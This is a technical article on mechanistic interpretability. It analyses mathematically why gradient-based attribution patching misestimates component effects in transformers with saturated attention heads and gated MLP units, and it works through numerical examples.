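# Where gradient-based attribution patching fails: saturated attention and gated MLP units

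## Activation patching and its gradient approximation

Attribution patching is a fast way to estimate which internal parts of a language model are responsible for a particular output. It is a method in mechanistic interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe as the study of a neural network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. The method approximates a slower experiment called activation patching, in which a researcher replaces the value one part of the model computed with the value the same part computed on a different prompt, runs the rest of the model, and measures how the output changes. Attribution patching estimates the results of all such experiments at once from a single gradient calculation. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, describe it as a standard step in automated circuit discovery,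 the search for the small set of components responsible for a behaviour.

The prediction assumes that the output changes linearly with each component. Transformers contain several functions that bend sharply or flatten out. Where such a function is nearly flat, its gradient is close to zero, so the method can miss a component with a large effect. In other cases, the estimate has the wrong sign.

### The parts of a transformer

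A transformer language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. The model keeps one vector for each token position, called the residual stream, and updates it at each layer. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes this update as the sum of the old vector, the output of the layer's attention heads, and the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron). Each component takes its input from the residual stream, so an early component can affect the logits both directly and through later components.

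Attention heads carry information from one position to another. At each position a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. To update position i, the head takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at each position j up to i, and divides by the square root of the vectors' length. The result is the attention score sᵢⱼ. The softmax function turns scores into attention weights:

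wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

The weights are positive and sum to one. The head uses them to average the values, applies one more linear map, and adds the result to the residual stream. The softmax is saturated when one score is so far above the others that its weight is almost 1 and the rest are almost 0. Modest changes in the scores then barely change the weights.

The MLP processes each position separately and consists of many units. In the older design, each unit computes a weighted sum of the residual stream's entries, called the pre-activation z, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it. The result, called the post-activation, scales a fixed vector that the unit adds back to the stream. One common function, GELU, multiplies z by the standard normal cumulative distribution function at z. Its output is close to z when z is large and positive. When z is well below zero, the output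 is close to zero and almost flat, and the unit is switched off.

A gated unit forms two weighted sums, a gate value g and a second linear value u (which has nothing to do with the value vectors of attention), and multiplies them after activating the gate:

h = SiLU(g) × u, with SiLU(g) = g / (1 + exp(−g))

An MLP built from such units is called a SwiGLU layer, or a GeGLU layer if the gate uses GELU. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) compared versions of one text model with equal parameter counts. These two designs had the lowest prediction error, with a log-perplexity of 1.633 for GeGLU and 1.636 for SwiGLU, against 1.677 for a plain ReLU layer. The paper offers no explanation for the gain. Major model families including PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen then adopted SwiGLU, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026), so a method that handles gated units poorly would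 be unreliable on many current models.

### Activation patching on one prompt pair

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, provides a convenient example with a pair of prompts. The clean prompt names the city Barcelona and asks for the country, so the model should answer "Spain". The contrasting prompt replaces Barcelona with Beijing, so the answer should be "China". The metric here is the logit of "Spain" minus the logit of "China", which rises as the model favours the correct answer to the clean prompt.

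The experiment then needs three runs. A researcher runs the model on the contrasting prompt and stores its activations, and runs it on the clean prompt and notes the metric. In the third run, again on the clean prompt, the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the stored value and lets everything downstream recompute. The effect of the component is

effect = metric after patching − metric on the clean prompt

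The tokens before the city name are identical in both prompts, and each position depends only on itself and earlier positions, so patching at those positions changes nothing. Much of the computation that recognises English or predicts that a country name comes next is also similar on both prompts, so the comparison cancels it out and isolates the computation that depends on which city is named.

Researchers call the components they patch nodes. Kramár and colleagues used two sets of nodes, one containing every MLP unit and the other containing the query, key, value and output of every attention head. They counted each token position separately, so the same unit at ten positions made ten nodes. For MLP units they patched the post-activation. Exact patching gives the same result for the pre-activation, but a gradient estimate is more accurate with the post-activation because it doesn't have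 to approximate the unit's own nonlinearity.

The sign of an effect does not identify an inhibitory component unless we also know on which prompt the component was active. Suppose the metric is 4 on the clean prompt, and one head lowers it by 1 there but would do nothing on the Beijing prompt. Patching removes this suppression, so the metric rises to 5 and the effect is +1. Now suppose a different head does nothing on the clean prompt and lowers the metric by 1 only when the city is Beijing. Patching adds this suppression, so the metric falls to 3 and the effect is −1. Both heads are inhibitory, yet their effects have opposite signs. The effect is also negative when patching removes ordinary support for the right answer.

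Conventions vary between papers. Kramár and colleagues used a loss as their metric, the negative log probability of the correct answer, which reverses every sign above. They also ranked components by absolute size. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched in the other direction, inserting clean activations into the run on the contrasting prompt. A head that suppresses the answer on the clean prompt then scores negative, because patching adds the suppression rather than removing it.

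A probability metric can miss heads that inhibit the correct answer. Zhang and Nanda tested GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which it should continue with "Mary". Two of its attention heads are known to make the correct name less likely. On the contrasting prompts, the probability of that name averaged 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03 on average. One of the two heads scored −0.022, which did not stand out from the ordinary spread across heads, so the probability metric missed it, although the logit difference detected it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, also prefer the logit difference because it is close to a linear function of the residual stream.

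Exact patching can also miss components that matter. If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, replacing only one leaves the output unchanged, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that some heads contribute only when another head fails. Attribution patching is meant to approximate the results of exact patching, including in these cases.

### The first-order estimate

Write M(a) for the metric as a function of one component's activation a, with the clean prompt held fixed and all later computation following from a. Let a be the activation on the clean prompt, a′ the activation on the contrasting prompt, and δ = a′ − a. Activation patching measures M(a + δ) − M(a). A Taylor expansion around the clean activation gives

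M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M(a)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + higher-order terms

where ∇M(a) is the gradient of the metric with respect to the activation and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps the first term and drops the rest:

estimate = ∇M(a)·δ

If a unit's activation is 0.2 for Barcelona and 0.5 for Beijing, and the metric's slope with respect to that activation is −2 at 0.2, the estimate is 0.3 × (−2) = −0.6. It is negative because the Beijing prompt increases the activation of a unit that lowers the metric. The estimate is exact if the slope stays at −2 from 0.2 to 0.5. But the formula uses only the slope at 0.2, so if the function is flat there and becomes steep before 0.5, the estimate is near zero, however large the true effect.

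Attribution patching needs two forward passes to get the activations on both prompts and one backward pass to get the gradient with respect to every intermediate activation. Estimating each component's effect then takes only a subtraction and a dot product. Exact patching needs a new forward pass for every component. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion MLP-unit nodes in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. At a hundred forward passes a second, patching them all would take about ten months for a single pair of prompts, and researchers usually want an average over many pairs.

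Attribution patching can fail because of the metric. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, point out that the method breaks down with KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's output distribution has moved from the original. KL divergence is zero before any patch and can never be negative, so the clean run is at a minimum, where the gradient is zero and every estimated effect is therefore zero too.

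### Patching connections

Components do not show how they are wired together. For that, researchers patch edges. An edge runs from an earlier component to a later one, and patching it changes the earlier component's output only as it enters the later component, while every other part of the model still receives the clean version. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, which makes exact patching still less affordable. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses the same first-order estimate:

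edge estimate = (change in the earlier component's output) · (gradient of the metric at the later component's input)

The gradient here measures only influence that passes through the later component. Syed and colleagues computed the scores for all edges from the same two forward passes and one backward pass, averaged each edge's score over prompt pairs, and kept the edges with the largest absolute scores as the circuit.

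### What Nanda proposed and expected

The method reached the interpretability field through a blog post by Neel Nanda, who had worked on it at Anthropic in early 2022. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that similar first-order formulas already existed for pruning networks. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda inserted clean activations into the contrasting run and therefore took the gradient on the contrasting prompt. The patching direction matters when a component is saturated, and so in a flat region, on one prompt but in a steep region on the other. The method can then miss the component's effect in one direction and overestimate it in the other.

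Nanda argued for the method mostly on grounds of speed. For GPT-2 XL and a prompt of 100 tokens, patching every head at every position takes 120,000 forward passes, while attribution patching takes about as much compute as four, making it some 30,000 times faster. There was less evidence for its accuracy. On the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 Small, the estimates followed exact patching well for the outputs of heads and for their queries, keys, values and attention weights, but badly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer. Nanda explained the residual-stream result partly by layer normalisation, which rescales the stream to a fixed size before each component uses it. To first order, this rescaling cancels any change that only lengthens or shortens the stream, so attribution patching estimates the effect of such a change as zero.

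In the post, Nanda also listed cases where the approximation should break, calling them "wild speculations". They included circuits in which a few MLP layers do most of the computation, early layers whose effects pass through many later ones, and circuits that depend on a few attention weights starting very close to zero or one. The approximation should have little trouble with a weight that moves from 0.3 to 0.7. In several of the listed cases, an activation starts in a region where the derivative is near zero, such as a saturated softmax or the negative tail of GELU, and the patch moves it out. The linear estimate is then close to zero while the true change is large. Moving an activation into a flat region produces an overestimate.

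Nanda suggested that attribution patching mostly fails where activation patching also fails. This is plausible when an outcome depends on two features at once, since changing only one of them may have no effect under either method. But it does not cover saturation, where exact patching finds a large effect that the gradient misses, as the post's own account of saturated regions shows.

### Why false negatives cost more

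Researchers usually use attribution patching only to shortlist components. Kramár and colleagues rank components by the absolute size of their estimates, then apply exact patching to them one at a time from the top, a step they call verification. A false positive, a component with a large estimate but a small true effect, wastes one forward pass. A false negative has a large true effect but a small estimate, so it sits far down the list. If the tenth most important component is ranked millionth, a researcher finds it only after a million forward passes, and has no particular reason to go that far. Much of the later work on improved estimates therefore aims to rank such components higher.

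Whether a sign error is harmless or serious depends on how the shortlist is made. If components are ranked by absolute score, one with a large estimate of the wrong sign still makes the shortlist, and verification corrects the sign. Nanda also mentions taking only the top positive scores. Under that rule, a component with a positive effect but a negative estimate is left off the list and becomes a false negative.

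Edge methods often skip verification because the ranking itself defines the circuit. Syed and colleagues got better results by running ACDC, an exact-patching search, on the edges that EAP kept. ACDC can remove edges that do not belong, but it cannot restore edges that EAP's gradient estimate has discarded.

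## Mathematical analysis of saturated attention

A head's queries and keys influence the rest of the model only through its attention weights, so a gradient estimate for either has to backpropagate through the softmax. Value patches avoid this nonlinearity because they don't change the weights, and for fixed weights the head's output is exactly linear in the values. The size of the error for a query or key patch depends on how many attention scores the patch changes.

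### One key and one query

Take a single query position i and replace the key at position j. The score on j is linear in the key, so the gradient gets its change exactly right. Call that change Δ. All the other scores stay where they were. Write sₖ for the score on position k, and collect the exponentials of the other scores into one constant, Z = Σₖ≠ⱼ exp(sₖ). The attention weight on j is then

p = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(sⱼ) + Z) = σ(sⱼ − log Z), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

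Kramár and colleagues note that when only one key varies, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid of that key's score. The weight p has log-odds log(p / (1 − p)) = sⱼ − log Z, which the patch shifts by exactly Δ. The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), so the first-order estimate of the change in weight is p(1 − p)Δ.

Suppose there is one other position, with a score of 0, so that log Z = 0. The score on j is 8 on the clean prompt and −2 after patching. The attention weight on j falls from 0.9997 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. The slope at a score of 8 is 0.000335, and multiplying it by the score change of 10 gives a predicted drop of 0.0034, about 260 times too small.

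Patching in the other direction starts at −2, where the slope is 0.105. The predicted rise is 1.05, which is 19% too large and would take the weight above 1. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 300 for the same pair of activations. Choosing the other direction doesn't always help. If the score moves from −8 to 8, the weight rises by 0.999, but the estimate from the gradient at either end is a change of 0.005.

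The slope p(1 − p) is largest when the log-odds are 0, where the weight is one half, and falls symmetrically on either side. The true change in weight equals Δ times the average slope between the old and new log-odds. If the new log-odds are no further from 0 than the old ones, the slope between them is never less than at the starting point, so the estimate is too small. Most patches from a deeply saturated starting point meet this condition. The estimate can be too large only if the patch ends in a flatter region than it started in.

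### From the weight to the metric

The change in weight matters only through what the head reads. Let uₖ be the amount the head would add to the metric if it put all its attention on position k, and assume that the metric is linear in the head's output. The head then contributes the weighted average of the uₖ. When only the score on j changes, the other weights grow or shrink together and keep their proportions. Their average contribution, ū, therefore stays fixed, and the head contributes p·uⱼ + (1 − p)·ū. With p′ for the weight after patching,

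exact effect = (p′ − p)(uⱼ − ū)

estimate = p(1 − p)Δ(uⱼ − ū)

The sigmoid is increasing, so p′ − p has the same sign as Δ. Since p(1 − p) is positive and uⱼ − ū appears in both lines, the estimate has the same sign as the exact effect. For one key, one query position and a linear metric, saturation at the starting point can therefore shrink the estimate but can't reverse its sign. Suppose full attention to j would lower the metric by 2 relative to the other positions. Reducing the sigmoid's input from 8 to −2 then raises the metric by 1.76, but the estimate is only +0.0067, small enough to make the key a false negative.

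In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) derive the same slope without assuming a linear metric, replacing uₖ with the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight. In their formula, the slope also vanishes when the attended positions all contribute the same amount, a case they call attention self-repair. Here uⱼ = ū and the exact effect of changing one key is also zero, so attribution patching matches exact patching.

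The sign result still holds under some departures from linearity. When one score changes, the head's output moves along a straight line between what it reads from j and what it reads from the other positions. If the metric only rises or only falls along that line, the signs still agree, but they can disagree if the metric changes direction. Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error in their tests to nonlinearity in the network downstream of the patched component, and show that it can change the sign of an estimate as well as its size. The linear assumption is safest when the metric is a logit difference and the head is a late one that writes almost directly to the logits.

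Saturation also shrinks the gradients of earlier heads that influence the answer by changing this query or key, because those gradients pass through the same softmax and are multiplied by the same factor p(1 − p). In edge attribution patching, the factor also scales the gradients for edges into the saturated head's query and key inputs. One saturated head can therefore cause attribution patching to miss several of the components that control it.

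### A patched query can reverse the sign

Replacing a query changes the scores on all positions at once. For example, a head with three positions might have scores that go from (6, 0, 0) on the clean prompt to (6, 2, 5) after patching. Attending only to position i would add uᵢ to the metric, where u = (0, 3, −1), so the first position is neutral, the second supports the correct answer and the third works against it.

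On the clean prompt, the head puts 0.995 of its attention on the neutral position and 0.0025 on each of the others. After the patch, it puts 0.721 on the neutral position, 0.265 on the inhibitory position and 0.013 on the remaining one. Its contribution to the metric falls from +0.005 to −0.226, so the exact effect is −0.231. The first-order estimate is +0.0024, which has the wrong sign and is about a hundred times too small.

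The reversal happens because the softmax depends on exponentials of the scores, while the gradient gives only a linear approximation. To first order, the second position counts for 3 × 2 = 6 and the third for −1 × 5 = −5, so the estimated net effect is slightly positive. But a score increase of 2 multiplies a position's exponential by 7.4, and an increase of 5 multiplies it by 148, so the inhibitory third position dominates the actual effect even though it contributes less per unit of attention.

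A general formula shows when this can occur. Let Δₖ be the change in the score on position k, and take averages and covariances over positions using the clean attention weights. Each new weight is the old one times exp(Δₖ), divided by the average of exp(Δ). With a linear metric it follows that

exact effect = Cov(u, exp(Δ)) / average of exp(Δ)

estimate = Cov(u, Δ)

If the score changes rank the positions in the same order as u, or in the opposite order, both covariances have the same sign by Chebyshev's sum inequality. Changing one key is a special case, because the score change is Δ at position j and 0 elsewhere. With only two positions, the rankings always agree or oppose each other, so a sign reversal needs at least three positions. In the example, the score changes rank the positions first, second, third, while u ranks them third, first, second.

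Mismatched rankings make a reversal possible but do not guarantee one. For small score changes, exp(Δ) is close to 1 + Δ, so the two covariances are nearly equal. The risk of reversal is greatest when a query patch raises several low scores by large, unequal amounts and the corresponding positions move the metric in different directions.

Moving from the patched scores back to (6, 0, 0) gives an exact effect of +0.231 and an estimate of +0.94. The estimate now has the correct sign but is about four times too large. Recomputing the softmax exactly for a patched query or key, as the QK fix does, would remove the error in this example because the metric is linear in the head's output.

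### A key has many readers

The one-key result covered one query position. The query at j and every later query can attend to the key at j, so replacing that key changes one score in each of their softmaxes. The total effect is approximately the sum of the effects through these queries, and it is exactly that sum if the metric is jointly linear in all the head's outputs. In models where several heads share the same keys, the sum also includes those heads.

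The estimate gives each query's contribution the correct sign but doesn't shrink all the contributions by the same factor. Suppose two queries read the key. For the first, the score falls from 8 to −2 as before, and attention to j supports the correct answer with uⱼ − ū = 1. Its exact contribution is −0.880 and its estimated contribution is −0.0034. For the second, the log-odds fall from 0 to −0.4, and attention to j opposes the correct answer with uⱼ − ū = −1. Its exact contribution is +0.099 and its estimated contribution is +0.100, because the sigmoid is nearly straight between 0 and −0.4.

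| | Exact effect | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First query, saturated | −0.880 | −0.003 |
| Second query, not saturated | +0.099 | +0.100 |
| Total for the key | −0.782 | +0.097 |

The gradient removes almost all of the larger contribution and keeps the smaller one, so the estimated total has the wrong sign. This reversal requires contributions of opposite sign, which can arise only if the key supports the answer at one query position and opposes it at another, or if the patch raises the key's score for some queries and lowers it for others.

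### The threshold at log(1/α)

In many cases, a head barely attends to a position on the clean prompt, and the patch makes it attend there. Let α be the head's small attention weight on that position on the clean prompt. The log-odds of this weight are about log α, so the position's score must rise by about log(1/α) relative to the other scores for the weight to reach one half. For α = 0.001, the required rise is about 6.9.

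| Rise in score, from α = 0.001 | New weight | True change | First-order estimate | Too small by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.052 | 0.051 | 0.004 | 13 |
| 7 | 0.523 | 0.522 | 0.007 | 75 |
| 10 | 0.957 | 0.956 | 0.010 | 96 |

As attention saturates and α shrinks, the gradient shrinks in proportion to α, while the threshold for a large change in attention grows only slowly. At α = 0.000001, the score has to rise by 13.8, twice as far as at α = 0.001, but the gradient is a thousand times smaller.

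*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) derives this threshold in a study of learned subspace interventions, which copy only part of a residual-stream state from one run into another, along a direction learned in training. Tanyel and Ayvaz wanted to explain why copying part of the state can change the output more than copying all of it. In one mechanism, given by their Proposition 8, copying along the learned direction pushes an attention score over the threshold, while copying the whole state does not.

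The proposition applies to one attention head in the first block after the patch, with its query at a later position than the patched one. The patch therefore leaves the head's query and its scores on all other positions unchanged. The change in the patched position's score is taken to first order in the patched state, and the values are held fixed. Let L = log(1/α) and t > 0. For small α, if the score rises by at most L − t, the weight stays at or below roughly σ(−t). If the score rises by at least L + t, the weight is at least σ(t). With t = 3, these bounds are about 5% and 95%, so almost the whole transition occurs within 6 units of score.

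Patching a whole state and patching only a learned direction can fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Suppose the two states differ in a direction orthogonal to the gradient of the head's score. Copying the whole state then leaves the score unchanged to first order. A learned direction halfway between the difference and the gradient still picks up part of the difference, so patching along it moves the state partly along the gradient. This can raise the score by up to half the product of the lengths of the difference and the gradient. If the increase exceeds L + t, the head switches its attention to another position, a switch the whole-state patch would not cause. A near-zero attribution estimate for the whole-state patch is therefore correct for this route, even when patching the learned direction has a large effect.

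Some of these assumptions are unnecessary for a patched key. Its score change is exact and its value stays fixed, so the threshold follows directly from the sigmoid. A patched residual-stream state first passes through layer normalisation to reach the key, and Tanyel and Ayvaz warn that their first-order treatment is accurate only for changes that are small relative to the state. In the first block after the patch, the median correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.93 to 0.99, depending on the model. But outside the name-completion tasks, the largest rise in attention occurred in that block at only 36 to 66% of the sites they examined, again depending on the model. At the remaining sites it occurred in a later block, which the proposition does not describe.

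Tanyel and Ayvaz also measured how much of a patch's effect depends on changes in attention. They copied whole states at 18,221 sites in six models of 124 million to 1 billion parameters, holding every later attention weight at its value in the run receiving the patch. With those weights fixed, the patches kept 0.90 of their summed effect. So for residual-stream patches on these tasks, most of the effect ran through the values that heads were already reading, where saturation causes no error. The figure doesn't apply to patched queries and keys, whose effect runs entirely through the attention weights.

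### Inhibitory heads that are idle on the clean prompt

An inhibitory head can have little effect on the clean prompt because it attends mostly to a neutral position, often the first token. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.001 to another token, and full attention to that token would suppress the correct answer and lower the metric by 3. The contrasting prompt supplies a query that raises only this token's attention score by 10. The last row of the table gives an exact effect of −2.87 and an estimate of −0.030, so attribution patching makes a strongly inhibitory query look only slightly inhibitory.

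If the new query also raises the score on a token that supports the answer, the estimate can be positive, as in the three-position example. That example also describes an idle inhibitory head that attends to the neutral first position. A small positive estimate for such a query is therefore weak evidence that the head helps.

The query switches at least one well-studied head on and off in this way. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) analyses L10H7, one of the two heads in GPT-2 Small that lower the correct name's logit on the John-and-Mary task. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends back to that token and lowers its logit, and it stops doing so if those layers no longer predict the token. On "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again, and the head suppresses it, which leaves more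 probability for "war".

McDougall and colleagues tested this matching in the head's weights, using the output direction of one token as the query and the processed embedding of another as the key. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the highest-scoring key belonged to the token being predicted. They caution that this idealised test doesn't fully represent the head's behaviour on real text. They also found that most of the head's effect on the loss went directly to the final logits, so assuming a linear metric should be reasonable for this head when the metric is a logit difference.

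Suppose earlier layers predict a repeated token on the contrasting prompt but not on the clean one. Patching the contrasting query into the clean run can switch the suppression on if the clean prompt contains that token. The estimate misses most of this change because it uses the gradient from the clean run, where the suppression is off. Estimates for an earlier head that makes the prediction have a similar problem, since part of that head's effect is to trigger the suppression.

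*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes a head that strongly suppresses names on the name-completion task but has a weaker role on a task about the colours of objects. On the colour task, the head splits a small amount of attention between the colour words and the answer to a worked example in the prompt, and most of the rest goes to the first token. A patch that moved its attention onto a colour word would start from the flat part of the sigmoid.

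Taking the gradient on the contrasting prompt, as Nanda originally did, improves the estimate for heads of this kind. In the example with a rise of 10, the attention weight on that prompt is 0.957, and the estimate is too small by a factor of 2.3 instead of 96. The same choice makes the estimate worse for a head that is active on the clean prompt and idle on the contrasting one.

Some suppressing heads are already active on ordinary prompts. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) identified the strongest head that suppresses a repeated name in each of three trained models, with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. These heads raise the metric by lowering a wrong answer, but the sigmoid behaves the same way whatever the sign of u. Their mean attention to the repeated name was 0.934, 0.336 and 0.527. At those weights, the slope p(1 − p) would be 0.06, 0.22 and 0.25 (the maximum is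 0.25). Even at 0.934, the estimate for a patch that lowered the score by 6 would be only 2.4 times too small. However, these means don't rule out saturation on individual prompts, since a mean of 0.5 could come from a head that attends fully on half the prompts and not at all on the rest.

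## Mathematical analysis of switched-off and gated MLP units

An attention weight always rises when its own score rises, so saturation can shrink the estimate for a single key but can't reverse its sign. GELU and SiLU, the activation functions in most modern MLPs, fall slightly before they rise. The gradient of a switched-off unit can therefore have the wrong sign even when the patch changes only one number. Gated units add a second source of error because they multiply two values that often change together.

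### The slope of a unit that is off

The older ReLU function outputs a unit's pre-activation z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. When z is negative, the unit is off and the slope is exactly zero, so the first-order estimate of the effect of patching z is zero however far the patch moves it.

GELU and SiLU are smooth, and their slopes are

GELU′(z) = Φ(z) + zφ(z)

SiLU′(z) = σ(z)(1 + z(1 − σ(z)))

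where Φ and φ are the standard normal cumulative distribution and density, and σ is the sigmoid. When z is negative enough, the terms multiplied by z outweigh the rest and the slope turns negative. For GELU this happens below about −0.75, where the function reaches its lowest value of −0.17. SiLU's lowest value is −0.278, at −1.278, according to *nGPT* (2024), which proposes a transformer built from unit-length vectors. To the left of these points, both functions climb back towards zero.

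| Pre-activation | ReLU slope | GELU slope | SiLU slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −0.083 | +0.072 |
| −2 | 0 | −0.085 | −0.091 |
| −4 | 0 | −0.0005 | −0.053 |
| −8 | 0 | −4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | −0.0023 |

SiLU has its most negative slope, about −0.10, at an input near −2.4, and its slope is still noticeable at −4. GELU flattens much faster, so a GELU unit with an input of −4 already behaves almost like a ReLU unit.

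A negative slope can give an estimate with the right sign. A patch that moves SiLU's input from −4 to −2 lowers its output from −0.07 to −0.24, and the estimated change is −0.11. The sign is wrong when the patch moves the input past the dip to a point where the output is higher than at the start. From −4, the input has to rise above about −0.16, and from −8 it has to rise almost to zero. The estimate therefore has the wrong sign for any patch that fully switches on a unit whose input starts below the dip.

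Treating negative slopes as zero would remove these sign errors, but it would also discard real effects, because trained models use the dip. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reports that setting only the negative pre-activations of a small group of units to zero made the model's predictions substantially worse and sharply lowered its scores on two grammar tests. Doing the same to many more units outside this group left the model's grammar largely intact.

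Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe a single unit in the last layer of the language model OLMo-7B. The unit usually removes the prediction "again", but when "again" is a plausible next word, the gate value can be slightly negative, and the unit then adds to that prediction. They chose this unit because it looked easy to interpret, and they did not test their interpretation by removing the unit.

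Attribution patching is more accurate for patches between two large positive gate values, because SiLU's slope stays close to 1 there and its response is nearly linear. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* found that trained SwiGLU models depend on this region and are sensitive to removing, capping or damping large positive gate outputs. It also found that models trained with a gate function that peaks and then declines performed almost as well as SwiGLU models. Such a function has a second region of negative slope beyond its peak, so attribution patching could also get the sign wrong for units with very large gate values.

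### A gated unit that switches on

Take a SwiGLU unit with output h = SiLU(g) × u. Its gate value g is −8 on the clean prompt and 4 on the contrasting prompt, and its second value u is 2 on both. Each unit of h lowers the metric by 1. SiLU(−8) is −0.003 and SiLU(4) is 3.928, so patching the gate value gives

exact effect = −1 × 2 × (3.928 + 0.003) = −7.86

The slope at −8 is −0.00235 and the gate value rises by 12, so

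estimate = −1 × 2 × (−0.00235) × 12 = +0.056

The patch switches on a strongly inhibitory unit, but the estimate wrongly indicates weak support for the correct answer. Its magnitude is also about 140 times too small, so this gate would be far down a list ranked by absolute size.

The wrong-signed estimate can be much larger when the gate value on the clean prompt is closer to zero. The next table varies only that value.

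| Clean gate value | Exact effect | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|
| −8 | −7.86 | +0.056 |
| −4 | −8.00 | +0.84 |
| −2.4 | −8.26 | +1.28 |
| −1 | −8.39 | −0.72 |

At a gate value of −2.4, the estimate is large enough that a researcher might mistake it for a real supporting effect. At −1, the estimate has the correct sign because the gate value is to the right of the dip, but it is still 12 times too small.

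A gate value of −8 may be unusual. *nGPT* rescales its gate inputs to give them a variance of about 1 if the vectors were random. About 95% of such inputs would fall between −2 and 2, so most off units would be near the dip, where estimates are larger and their sign depends on the starting point. Training can move gate values well away from this random baseline, and the spread differs between models.

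Including the second-order term of the Taylor expansion makes the estimate in the first example worse. SiLU's second derivative at −8 is −0.0020, so the function curves downwards there. Including this curvature changes the estimate from +0.056 to +0.35, further from the exact −7.86. Zhang and Wang bound the error remaining after a second-order correction by a third-derivative constant times the cube of the patch length, divided by six. They give SiLU's largest third derivative as about 0.308. For a gate change of 12, the bound on the error in SiLU's output is 89, while the true change is only 3.93. For a gate change of 1, the bound is 0.05, so it is useful for small patches but almost uninformative for a unit that switches fully on.

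### Active units and their estimates

If we swap the two prompts, the unit is active on the clean prompt and the patch turns it off. Removing the inhibition raises the metric by 7.86. The slope at 4 is 1.053, so the estimate is

estimate = −1 × 2 × 1.053 × (−12) = +25.3

The sign is now correct, but the estimate is about 3.2 times too large. The linear approximation has the output keep falling as the gate value drops below zero, but the output actually levels off. For a ReLU gate, the estimate would be exactly (4 + 8) / 4 = 3 times too large. The overestimate grows when a weakly active gate moves deep into the flat region. For a SiLU gate that falls from 1 to −8, the estimate is about 11 times too large.

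So for gate values, attribution patching misses dormant inhibition and can overstate active inhibition. The two versions of the example have exact effects of the same size, but their estimates differ by a factor of about 450. For a unit that supports the correct answer, every sign reverses but the arithmetic is otherwise the same, so the bias depends on whether a unit is active rather than on whether it inhibits the answer.

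We can't tell from a gated unit's output vector alone whether the unit is inhibitory. Gerstner and Schütze point out that when the gate is strongly open, the unit's output has the same sign as u. The same unit can therefore add its output vector to the residual stream in one context and subtract it in another. In the example, changing u from 2 to −2 turns the inhibition into support.

Their analysis of weights also suggests where dormant inhibition might be found. They compared what units read and write in 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In early and middle layers, units tend to write directions similar to those their second value reads. In the last few layers the typical relation reverses, and more units remove the direction they detect. Some do this conditionally, because the second value measures a concept while the gate responds to something else,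 such as whether a verb should come next. Such a unit can be off on the clean prompt and remove a prediction on the contrasting one. However, the analysis used only weights, so it does not show how often this happens or how much it affects the output.

### When both factors change

The examples so far changed only the gate value. An earlier attention head usually affects both the gate value and the second value, because both are weighted sums of the same residual stream. Write a for the activated gate SiLU(g), and b for the second value u. If they change by Δa and Δb, the unit's output changes by

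(a + Δa)(b + Δb) − ab = bΔa + aΔb + ΔaΔb

The first-order estimate includes the first two terms but omits ΔaΔb. It also approximates Δa as the slope of SiLU times the change in g, which adds a second error when the gate is flat.

The missing term can account for the whole effect. Suppose g and u are both 0 on the clean prompt, and patching a head raises both to 3. The unit's output rises from 0 to 2.858 × 3 = 8.57. If each unit of output lowers the metric by 1, the exact effect is −8.57. The estimate is exactly 0 because it multiplies each factor's change by the other factor's clean value, and both clean values are 0. This happens even though the gate isn't saturated, as SiLU's slope at 0 is one half.

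Gerstner and Schütze describe a common arrangement that could produce such cases, which they call double checking. The weights for the gate value and the second value point in nearly perpendicular directions, yet both respond to the same concept. In their two-dimensional illustration, the weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the concept is (1, 1), which has a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with each. A head that writes this concept to the residual stream raises both factors. If both start near zero, the first-order estimate misses nearly all of the head's effect through the unit.

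The missing term can also decide the sign. Suppose the activated gate rises from 0.5 to 3.5 while the second value rises from −1 to 2:

| Term | Change in the unit's output |
|---|---|
| bΔa = −1 × 3 | −3 |
| aΔb = 0.5 × 3 | +1.5 |
| ΔaΔb = 3 × 3 | +9 |
| Total | +7.5 |

The first two terms sum to −1.5. If the output again lowers the metric by 1 per unit, the exact effect is −7.5 and the estimate is +1.5. On the clean prompt the second value is negative, so opening the gate further would raise the metric. But the patch also makes the second value positive, so the wider gate increases the output and lowers the metric. This sign error can occur without a flat activation function, since the calculation used the exact change in the activated gate.

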